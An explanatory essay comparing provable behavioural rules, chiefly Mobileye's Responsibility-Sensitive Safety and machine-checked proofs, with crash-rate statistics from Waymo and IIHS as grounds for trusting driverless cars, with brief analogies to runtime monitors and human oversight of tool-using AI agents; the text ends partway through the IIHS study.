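# Formal behavioural contracts versus statistical evidence as grounds for trusting AI agents

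## Proof and track record: two grounds for trusting a machine

People can trust a machine to act on its own because they have a proof that it follows stated rules, or because they have a record showing that it seldom fails. Engineers, companies and regulators have argued over these two grounds for trusting driverless cars since about 2016. Anyone who oversees an AI agent now faces the same choice. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools that change files, accounts, websites or other systems.

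Suppose a regulator must decide whether a driverless car may carry passengers. One company offers a proof that its car will never run into the vehicle ahead, so long as certain assumptions hold. Another offers a logbook of fifty million miles, including crashes. The regulator cannot learn from the proof whether its assumptions hold on the city's streets, or from the logbook what the second car will do in a snowstorm if it has never driven in one.

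In California two agencies share this decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit once it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The California Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes these roles and approves an expansion by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

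California requires some of each kind of evidence. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require the maker of an ordinary-sized car to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The maker must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The mileage requirement is small. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, uses a 2013 US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of driving would cause about a thousandth of a death on average. A car a hundred times deadlier than the average human driver would still have about a 90% chance of completing the test without killing anyone.

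### Contracts, guarantees, rates and intervals

A formal contract is a precise set of conditions on a system's behaviour that someone can check or prove. It usually takes the form "if these assumptions hold, this will not happen". For example, a contract might state that if the map shows the correct speed limit, the car never exceeds it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists a speed-limit rule like this as one way to define safety and miles driven without an accident as another. The participants left open how to write a single specification language that could express both.

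A conditional guarantee is a proof that a property holds if listed assumptions are true. For example, we can prove that a car will stop within 44 metres if it is travelling at no more than 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), starts to brake within half a second without speeding up first, and then loses at least 6 metres per second of speed every second. It covers at most 10 metres before braking and at most 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, while braking. Every proof about a physical machine is conditional in this way. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim (2024) points out that nobody verifies that Newton's laws are correct, only that if they are, the car will not crash in some situation.

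Statistical evidence is an estimate of a system's failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. The estimate is drawn from use or tests and has a stated uncertainty. For example, Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers in 2013 give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

The uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, most often 95%. A fleet with 4 crashes in a million miles has a rate of 4 per million, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 10.2. With 400 crashes in 100 million miles, the rate is the same but the interval shrinks to between 3.6 and 4.4. For more than about 30 failures, Kalra and Paddock approximate the interval as (*x* ± 1.96√*x*)/*n*, where *x* is the number of failures and *n* the number of miles.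 The relative error is therefore 1.96/√*x*, which depends on the number of failures and not directly on the miles, so a very safe system takes a very long time to measure.

### What a proof covers and what a record covers

The braking proof above covers every speed up to 20 metres per second, including speeds that no test driver ever tried. Proofs are attractive because a few lines of algebra settle infinitely many cases. But on ice, where the brakes slow the car by only 1 metre per second each second, the same car needs 210 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the 44-metre figure no longer applies because the proof assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve on ice.

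Unlike a proof, a driving record doesn't depend on a list of assumptions about brakes and roads. If the fleet drove on ice, the record includes those miles, along with any faults that engineers didn't think to model. But the record supports conclusions only about similar driving. People may use a system in conditions that differ from those in which it was measured, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers and acknowledges two such gaps. Its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither set of figures includes snowy driving, and its human benchmark excludes freeways.

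The second gap became important in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the DMV had barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective work. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which it called an imminent hazard. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit.

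The DMV could reach this decision without disputing Waymo's crash figures. Those figures compare crashes with a surface-street benchmark, and the DMV was worried about freeway conduct that had not yet caused a crash. In effect, it was enforcing a rule (stay out of closed lanes) against a company with a good record.

Conditions can also shift because the machine itself changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) went further in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, arguing that testing must start again from zero after a change to even one line of the planning software. This seems too strong, because a new version normally shares most of its behaviour with the old one, so the old miles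 still count as evidence. How much they count is a matter of judgement, which the confidence interval does not reflect. California's rules take a middle course. According to the law firm Covington (2026), any of seven specified changes, from the level of automation to the days of operation, requires a modified permit and therefore more test miles. A proof can also lapse when the code changes, but engineers can redo it without more road testing.

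### The parts of a driverless car and of an AI agent

Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, divide the work of a driverless car into three stages. In sensing, the car works out where the lanes are, which shapes are vehicles and how fast they are moving. Companies disagree about the equipment this takes, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. In planning, also called driving policy, the car decides what to do, such as changing lanes or overtaking. In acting, it turns the decision into steering, acceleration and braking. The researchers set acting aside because control theory already covers it well.

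Engineers can test sensing by recording thousands of hours of driving, labelling what was really there, and running each new version of the software on the same data. Planning is harder to test this way because other drivers react to what the car does. If the new software would have pulled out two seconds earlier, the recording does not show how the lorry behind would have responded. The Mobileye paper, which sets out the best-known formal approach to driving safety, therefore offers a proof for planning but relies on statistical evidence for sensing, in the form of measured error rates, with a dataset on the order of 100,000 hours.

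An AI agent works in a loop. An overseer, usually a person, sets the task and decides what the agent may access. The model reads the task and writes a call to a tool, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the call in the environment (the files, accounts or websites the agent can reach) and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and so on until it stops. For example, an agent tidying a customer database might search for duplicate entries, read the resulting list, and issue a command to delete half of them.

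In an agent, reading the results of tool calls roughly corresponds to the car's sensing, choosing the next call to its planning, and running that call to its acting. But a language model interprets the text and chooses the next step in one pass through one network, so engineers have no separate list of detected objects to write rules about. The braking formula uses speed, distance and friction to predict whether a car will stop in time, but no comparable law predicts the harm a delete command does, which depends on what was in the rows and who needed them. However, a tool call is a discrete piece of text that a program can inspect before the call runs. A program that does this, called a runtime monitor, checks each proposed action against a contract while the agent works and can block it.

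People stay involved in both cases. Sataua notes that remote staff can step in when a Waymo car has trouble, and an agent's overseer may have to approve certain actions or may be able to stop its work.

### Safe components, safe decisions, safe outcomes

"Safe" can describe a machine's parts, its choices or what happens to the people around it. The Mobileye paper separates the first two. Functional safety concerns hazards from hardware failures and software bugs, and the car industry has a detailed standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions, assuming its hardware and software work without error. A car with flawless brakes, sensors and processors can still drive into a crowd if its driving logic is bad. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of no standard for nominal safety and set out to supply one.

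Good parts and good decisions together do not ensure a good outcome. In the paper's example, a car in heavy traffic has other vehicles on every side, and one of them may hit it whatever it does. The Mobileye researchers therefore aimed to prove that a car will never cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one.

Crash statistics measure outcomes. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault, and rates each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. The two sides of the driving dispute are therefore often measuring different things. For example, a car that brakes hard at every shadow might never cause a crash as the contract defines it, but still be hit from behind many times.

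The database agent can go wrong at the same levels. Functional safety concerns whether its delete tool removes exactly the rows named in the command, and nominal safety concerns whether the model picked the right rows. The outcome is whether customers still receive their orders next week, which may depend on things that neither the model nor the tool could access, such as another program that relied on the duplicates.

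### The driving dispute from 2016 to 2026

- 2016: Kalra and Paddock calculated that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release, because the job would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles.
- 2017: Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of what a car must do so as never to cause a crash. They called the attempt to guarantee safety by accumulating miles "naive at best".
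- 2019: Philip Koopman and other engineers examined what the RSS formulas take for granted about the physical world, such as the grip and slope of the road.
- 2024: AI safety researchers took up RSS as a test of whether proofs can work outside software. Manheim argued that a car could be provably safe in the narrow sense of not causing accidents. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that nobody can prove safety in an open world, and suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim changed the title of the post accordingly. Another commenter was less easily satisfied, and objected that RSS proves things only about a toy world.
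- 2026: By the end of June Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, roughly two hundred times the distance that Google's cars had covered when RAND did its sums, and reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same streets.

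## The case for provable rules: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No car can be sure of avoiding every crash in heavy traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car can stay out of such traffic only by staying parked. They therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They wanted to prove from rules that a car would behave this way, because they estimated that it would take about thirty billion miles of driving to demonstrate the fatality rate they thought society would demand.

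RSS bases its definition of "causing" a crash on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and the standard changes over time. Drivers rely on assumptions about the worst that others will do, for example that the car ahead may brake hard but will not suddenly reverse. Mobileye's *RSS explained* contrasts explicit rules like speed limits, which are easy for a driverless car to follow, with implicit ones like how much room to leave. RSS attempts to write the implicit rules as formulas.

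### Three tests for a rule

Many rules could count as "reasonable care", so the researchers set three tests. A rule must be sound, meaning it agrees with how people interpret the duty of care; useful, meaning a car can follow it and still drive with some agility; and efficiently verifiable, meaning engineers can prove that a car obeys it.

The paper's example of a useless rule is that a car may change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust their speed. The rule is careful, but in dense traffic a car that obeyed it would wait for a gap and block the road behind it.

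Verifying that a car will drive safely is hard because a move that looks harmless now could lead, many steps later, to a crash that is the car's fault, and nobody can search every possible future to rule this out. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore uses rules that a car can check using only the current situation, chosen so that a car that always passes the check never causes a crash.

### The minimum following distance

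The simplest case is a single-lane road on which nobody reverses. The rear car needs a gap that lets it stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes. RSS calculates the gap from a worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect, while the rear car takes a moment to react, speeds up throughout that moment and then brakes only moderately. The calculation uses these quantities:

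- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the strongest acceleration the rear car may apply during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car may apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ because of its original speed and another ½·a·ρ² because it is accelerating. By then it is travelling at v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/(2·b) before it stops, so braking adds (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum gap is therefore

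d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative, as it can when the front car is much the faster of the two. It is enough to compare the places where the cars stop because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the rear car is the faster one, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the very start or when both cars are stationary.

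Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers about 10.4 metres while it responds, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres.

Human drivers often learn the two-second rule instead, which Mobileye describes as a way to leave a safe distance without calculating speeds, reaction times and braking ability. At 20 metres per second it gives 40 metres, almost the same distance as RSS. The two rules diverge at other speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same settings, RSS requires 16 metres at 10 metres per second, where the two-second rule gives 20. At 30 metres per second, RSS requires 83 metres and the two-second rule gives 60.

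The required gap depends heavily on the settings. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly (an infinite b_max), it would have to treat every moving vehicle as stationary, and the 43-metre gap would grow to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that this would prevent normal traffic flow. But if b_max is too low, a front car may brake harder than the proof allows for, and the guarantee no longer holds. They also observe that motorway drivers at 30 metres per second commonly leave much less than 45 metres, so a car that insisted on 83 would hardly pass their own test of usefulness. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 cuts the 83 metres to 42, but makes braking harsher for the passengers.

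### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must never brake harder than b_max.

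A car that obeys this rule never runs into the one ahead, which can be proved by induction. The proof divides the drive into stretches that each begin at a safe moment. The first begins when the rear car sets off, which it may do only if the gap is safe. If the gap never becomes dangerous after a stretch begins, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to pass through a dangerous gap before touching. If the gap does become dangerous, it is then exactly the minimum, which leaves just enough room for a car that reacts on time and brakes at b_min. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops without hitting anything and waits until it is safe to move. In both cases a new stretch begins, and the same argument applies to it.

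RSS deals with nearby vehicles one at a time. The car works out how much each vehicle limits its acceleration and obeys the strictest limit, which satisfies the rest. This works only because the researchers chose duties that don't conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking lorry ahead would have to speed up and slow down at once. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and needs a different kind of proof.

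### The five rules

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, the first of which is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. It also requires cars that meet head-on in one lane to brake, and the one driving the wrong way must brake harder.

To distinguish a reckless cut-in from an ordinary lane change, the model also needs a safe sideways distance. Two cars are far enough apart sideways if they could drift towards each other for the whole response time, then correct themselves, and still have a small margin between them. Cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car almost alongside another starts to move across, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the car moving across must stop doing so. If it changes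 lanes well ahead and the gap behind it shrinks later, the lengthways distance becomes unsafe last, and the car behind must brake.

The rule for junctions is that right of way "is given, not taken". A car with a green light has priority, but it must stop for another car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. It must also brake for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light, provided it is far enough away to stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for that, the car is not responsible under the model.

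Poor visibility is harder to handle, because a car cannot respond to something it cannot detect. If it had to assume that a vehicle might come from behind any wall at any speed, it could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. The car must drive slowly enough to respond safely to anyone who keeps within them. The software may assume, for example, that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dash into the road. Some people will find that assumption hard to accept, even if it is a sound reading of the law.

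The last rule is that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. It applies when somebody else has failed to respond properly. The car predicts where the other vehicle will go if it carries on as it is, and looks for a way to brake or swerve that avoids a collision and ends in a safe position. If there is one that doesn't break its duties to anyone else on the road, the car must take it. Mobileye's guide to the rules adds that the car may cross lane markings or use the shoulder to avoid the crash.

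### Blame and "utopia"

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it was involved and did not make the proper response. A car that always responds properly is therefore blameless by definition, but that alone proves nothing about safety. The researchers also had to show that two cars that both respond properly cannot collide, since otherwise a crash could happen with nobody responsible.

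The proof extends the induction from one lane to several. When a situation becomes dangerous, each car brakes in whichever direction its duty requires, so the two stop closing on each other before they touch. Once they are safe again, the argument restarts from there. So if two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them broke the rules, and if everyone complied there would be no crashes, a result the researchers call "utopia".

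Hidden vehicles complicate the question of blame. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits it. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one may be clearly responsible in such a case.

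They prove that utopia survives this complication, because if the leader had also complied, it would have braked in time and the follower would have braked behind it. The proof starts with short distances and extends to longer ones. Two road users ten centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If a more distant pair cannot, a third road user must be between them, closer to each than they are to each other. By the earlier steps, that third road user is already responding properly to both. Neither of the hidden pair can then dismiss the other's presence as unreasonable, so both must drive as though they could see each other. As written, the proof covers only views blocked by another road user. When a building or fence blocks the view, the argument has to rest on the speeds drivers may assume of each other.

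Utopia is better read as a check on the rules than as a forecast. It shows that RSS never requires one driver to do something that makes another compliant driver crash. Hasuo (2022) calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

### The logic of RSS and its machine-checked proofs

Hasuo rebuilt RSS as a set of separate rules, one for each driving scenario. Each rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The condition may use only current quantities, such as the gap and speeds, so a computer can check it instantly. The rule is safe if carrying out the response whenever the condition is true leads to no collision. The condition plays the same role as a precondition in programming theory, where one proves that a program will run correctly if certain facts hold when it starts.

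A rule must also ensure that a car carrying out the response behaves responsibly itself, or other cars could not rely on it. Hasuo describes the principles as contracts between road users because each car may assume that the others follow them and must follow them in return. The safety requirement can be a theorem, but the responsibility requirement has only an informal argument to support it, because the principles, such as not cutting in recklessly, are ordinary sentences without an exact meaning. Some assumptions come from outside the principles. For example, Hasuo's proof for the following distance assumes that a comet will not hit the car in front and stop it dead.

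To prove a whole car safe, engineers would have to show that at every moment either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a response it began while that condition held. Hasuo sees this as difficult because modern driving software includes machine-learned parts that are very hard to prove anything about, and because engineers would have to write rules for a great many scenarios.

To get around both problems, he uses an older design called the simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a black box, drives most of the time and aims for comfort and progress. A simple controller implements only the proper responses. A switch monitors the RSS conditions and hands control to the simple controller when they are about to fail. The proof then needs to cover only the switch and the simple controller, and rules for even a few scenarios are useful. In scenarios that no rule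 covers, the system relies on the complex controller alone.

Hasuo (2022) noted that the existing proofs were written by hand, which leaves room for error, and recommended interactive theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof while a person guides it. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used one of the provers he named, KeYmaera X, to check the lengthways part of RSS. KeYmaera X handles systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. In their model, a car with a safe gap may choose any acceleration within its limits, and a car without one must make the proper response. They proved that no sequence of allowed choices leads to a collision, whether the cars are travelling the same way or meeting head-on. The key step was to find a fact that stays true throughout the drive. For cars travelling the same way, it is that the rear car's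 possible stopping point is never beyond the front car's.

They also proved that the safe distance is optimal. If the gap is even slightly shorter than the formula requires, some allowed behaviour ends in a crash. To let cars drive closer together, engineers or regulators must therefore change the settings or give the car more ways to respond. Hasuo cites work that lets the car swerve as well as brake, so that the rule allows more useful behaviour.

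A proof about a model does not automatically cover the software in a car. Strauss and Mitsch first proved that a controller that makes one definite choice at each step never does anything the general model forbids, so the model's safety proof applies to it too. They then translated controllers of this kind into Python and proved that the translation adds no new behaviour. The second proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, a gap they say other methods can close.

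They also generated a runtime monitor from the model and tested it in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller. The rear car kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun its proper response, and later hit the car in front. The monitor raised the alarm at the moment of the violation, when switching to the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

The sideways rules remain unproved by this method. The lengthways argument relies on a car having to stop before it can reverse, so it does not apply directly to sideways motion, where a car can drift left and then right without pausing. The machine-checked results therefore cover only following and head-on encounters in a single lane. For cut-ins, junctions and hidden pedestrians, the case still rests on the proofs in the 2017 paper.

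### What a regulator would gain

RSS gives regulators numbers they can read and debate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that regulation should set the response time and the braking and acceleration limits, with different values for people and machines and for wet or icy roads. These are decisions about how much caution society wants, and the formula shows how each one changes the required gap. Hasuo quotes one published set of values with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared, and the same braking limits as in the example above. At 20 metres per second, these values reduce the gap from 43 metres to 34.

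After a crash, investigators with the recorded positions and speeds can find when the situation became dangerous and check who then failed to respond. Mobileye's researchers have analysed a set of typical pre-crash situations from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in this way. A neural network trained on driving data provides no comparable explanation of its behaviour. Hasuo adds that manufacturers would also welcome a clear boundary, because unclear liability exposes them to unpredictable costs. The regulator should probably keep in mind that a supplier to manufacturers proposed this boundary.

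The check also works independently of the planner. Under the simplex design, a company can retrain its planning software every week without redoing the safety proof, so long as the switch and the simple controller stay the same. This addresses the researchers' complaint that a record of miles loses its value when the code changes. But the proof assumes that the sensors report gaps and speeds correctly. Hasuo points out that the margin by which a car satisfies the RSS conditions can also serve as a safety score, so a regulator could compare two cars that have never crashed.

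Nvidia published a rival to RSS, called the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space they would sweep through while carrying it out. A car must not act in ways that make its own space overlap with anybody else's. Both models depend on whether everyone still has a way to stop, which is easier to check than a prediction of what everyone will do.

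### RSS in use by late 2026

Standards bodies took an interest in RSS early. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China approved a standard in 2019 that bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS. Hasuo calls the work on IEEE 2846, an engineering standard on how automated vehicles make decisions, a notable effort to use RSS. A software library also implements some of the rules for use with driving simulators.

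It is harder to tell how large a part RSS plays in Mobileye's own cars today. Mobileye's company description in a press release shortly before January 2026 listed RSS among its pioneering technologies. The description in its June 2026 announcement of a robotaxi business did not, and the announcement mentioned only "robust safety frameworks". This is weak evidence, since companies rewrite such descriptions for many reasons. Mobileye has also told investors that it trains its driving policy in simulators that can run a billion hours of driving overnight. A policy trained this way could still have an RSS check around it, much as in Hasuo's design.

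The inventors of RSS now give statistics a larger role. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, describe the average time between failures as a key benchmark that is easy to grasp and measure. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises a longer paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three colleagues, who argue that this benchmark is important but insufficient. They require a driverless car to be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers and also to take no unreasonable risks, and the company must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. The second requirement continues the idea behind RSS, which also states which dangers a driver may ignore.

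Mobileye has so far mostly supplied its self-driving system to other companies. Its largest project is with Volkswagen, which plans commercial services in six cities by late 2027 and more than 100,000 vehicles by the end of 2033, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Reports Fiscal 2025 Revenue of $1.894 Billion*. Mobileye aimed to remove the project's safety drivers during 2026. In mid-2026, according to Mobileye, Volkswagen's ride service MOIA had only recently begun carrying the public in Hamburg, with safety drivers on board. In June, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would also run its own driverless service, starting in 2027 with about 100 vehicles in a large US city and growing to about 17,000 over the following five years.

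## The case for measured performance: crash rates against human drivers

Under RSS, a car is not responsible for hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van too late for it to stop. A crash record still includes the child's injury. It also includes injuries from causes that no engineer modelled, because nobody has to specify a cause before counting the harm. People mainly want safer cars to reduce deaths and injuries, and a crash record measures injuries directly. Outsiders can also check the record without seeing the company's code if the crash and mileage data are public.

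A crash record leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. It also means little without an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, which is much harder to get than a count of the fleet's own crashes.

### How to make a fair comparison

Waymo's crash count starts with the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021 on crashes involving their automated vehicles. Companies must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, whoever caused it. To keep the comparison with human drivers even, Waymo then removes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police databases do not count such vehicles either. But if a Waymo car stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, that crash does not appear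 in Waymo's rate.

Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. Minor collisions are a poor basis for comparison because companies report nearly all of theirs and human drivers report few. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo puts a crash in the most severe group if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury. It does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

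The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company adds up only its own cars' crashes and miles, so the fair comparison is with one in 100. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

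NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That means there are probably about 100 injury crashes for every 68 the police know about, so correcting for this raises the human injury rate by 47%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city. Nobody has a similar estimate for airbag crashes. Waymo leaves both the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks uncorrected, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should.

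Robotaxis also spend much of their time in busy districts, where human drivers crash more. If a city's human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown, the city's average is 2.8. A fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. Waymo reweights its benchmarks this way using small map cells. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

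The last step is to calculate confidence intervals. People drive billions of miles a year in these cities, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same 271.3 million miles. Waymo reported a difference of 841 injury crashes when it announced these results, which implies that its cars had about 183 and human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

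The injury rates by city are:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

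Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. The percentages therefore differ mostly because human driving is more dangerous in some cities than in others, or because the benchmark makes it appear so.

Waymo's figure for the reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few events. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in its December 2025 release, which covered 170.7 million miles, then 94% in March 2026 and 95% in June. The published numbers imply three serious-injury crashes in each release, while the number expected of human drivers rose from 38 to 50 and then to 58. Waymo therefore seems to have driven another 100 million miles without another serious-injury crash. This may be partly due to delayed paperwork, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. With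 only three events, the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

The reduction also differs greatly by type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers, to June 2026 | Waymo, to June 2026 | Reduction | Reduction to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 44% |
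| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 96% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 78% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 85% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 69% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 81% |

Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo car, another vehicle hits it from behind, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent. Waymo's record would probably look even better if it excluded crashes where Waymo was blameless.

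### Company studies and insurance claims

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo's own staff. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles, through October 2023, and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Both papers appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, but reviewers normally judge the method without recounting the crashes.

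Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, worked with Waymo to study liability claims instead, in which other people seek compensation for injury or damage. People have a financial reason to file these claims, so counting them avoids much of the trouble with police reports. According to Waymo, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

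The second study also examined whether Waymo benefits simply from using modern cars. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with human drivers in vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. But liability claims depend partly on who seems to be at fault, so these figures are not a pure measure of harm. Waymo employees also co-wrote both studies.

### The independent IIHS study

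The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own count in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, it removed minor crashes from the driverless total, whereas Waymo added the missing crashes to the human total.

The three researchers downloaded the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident was not a crash, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring damage that mattered only because the car carried expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases still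 in dispute. They counted the 159 crashes for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe".

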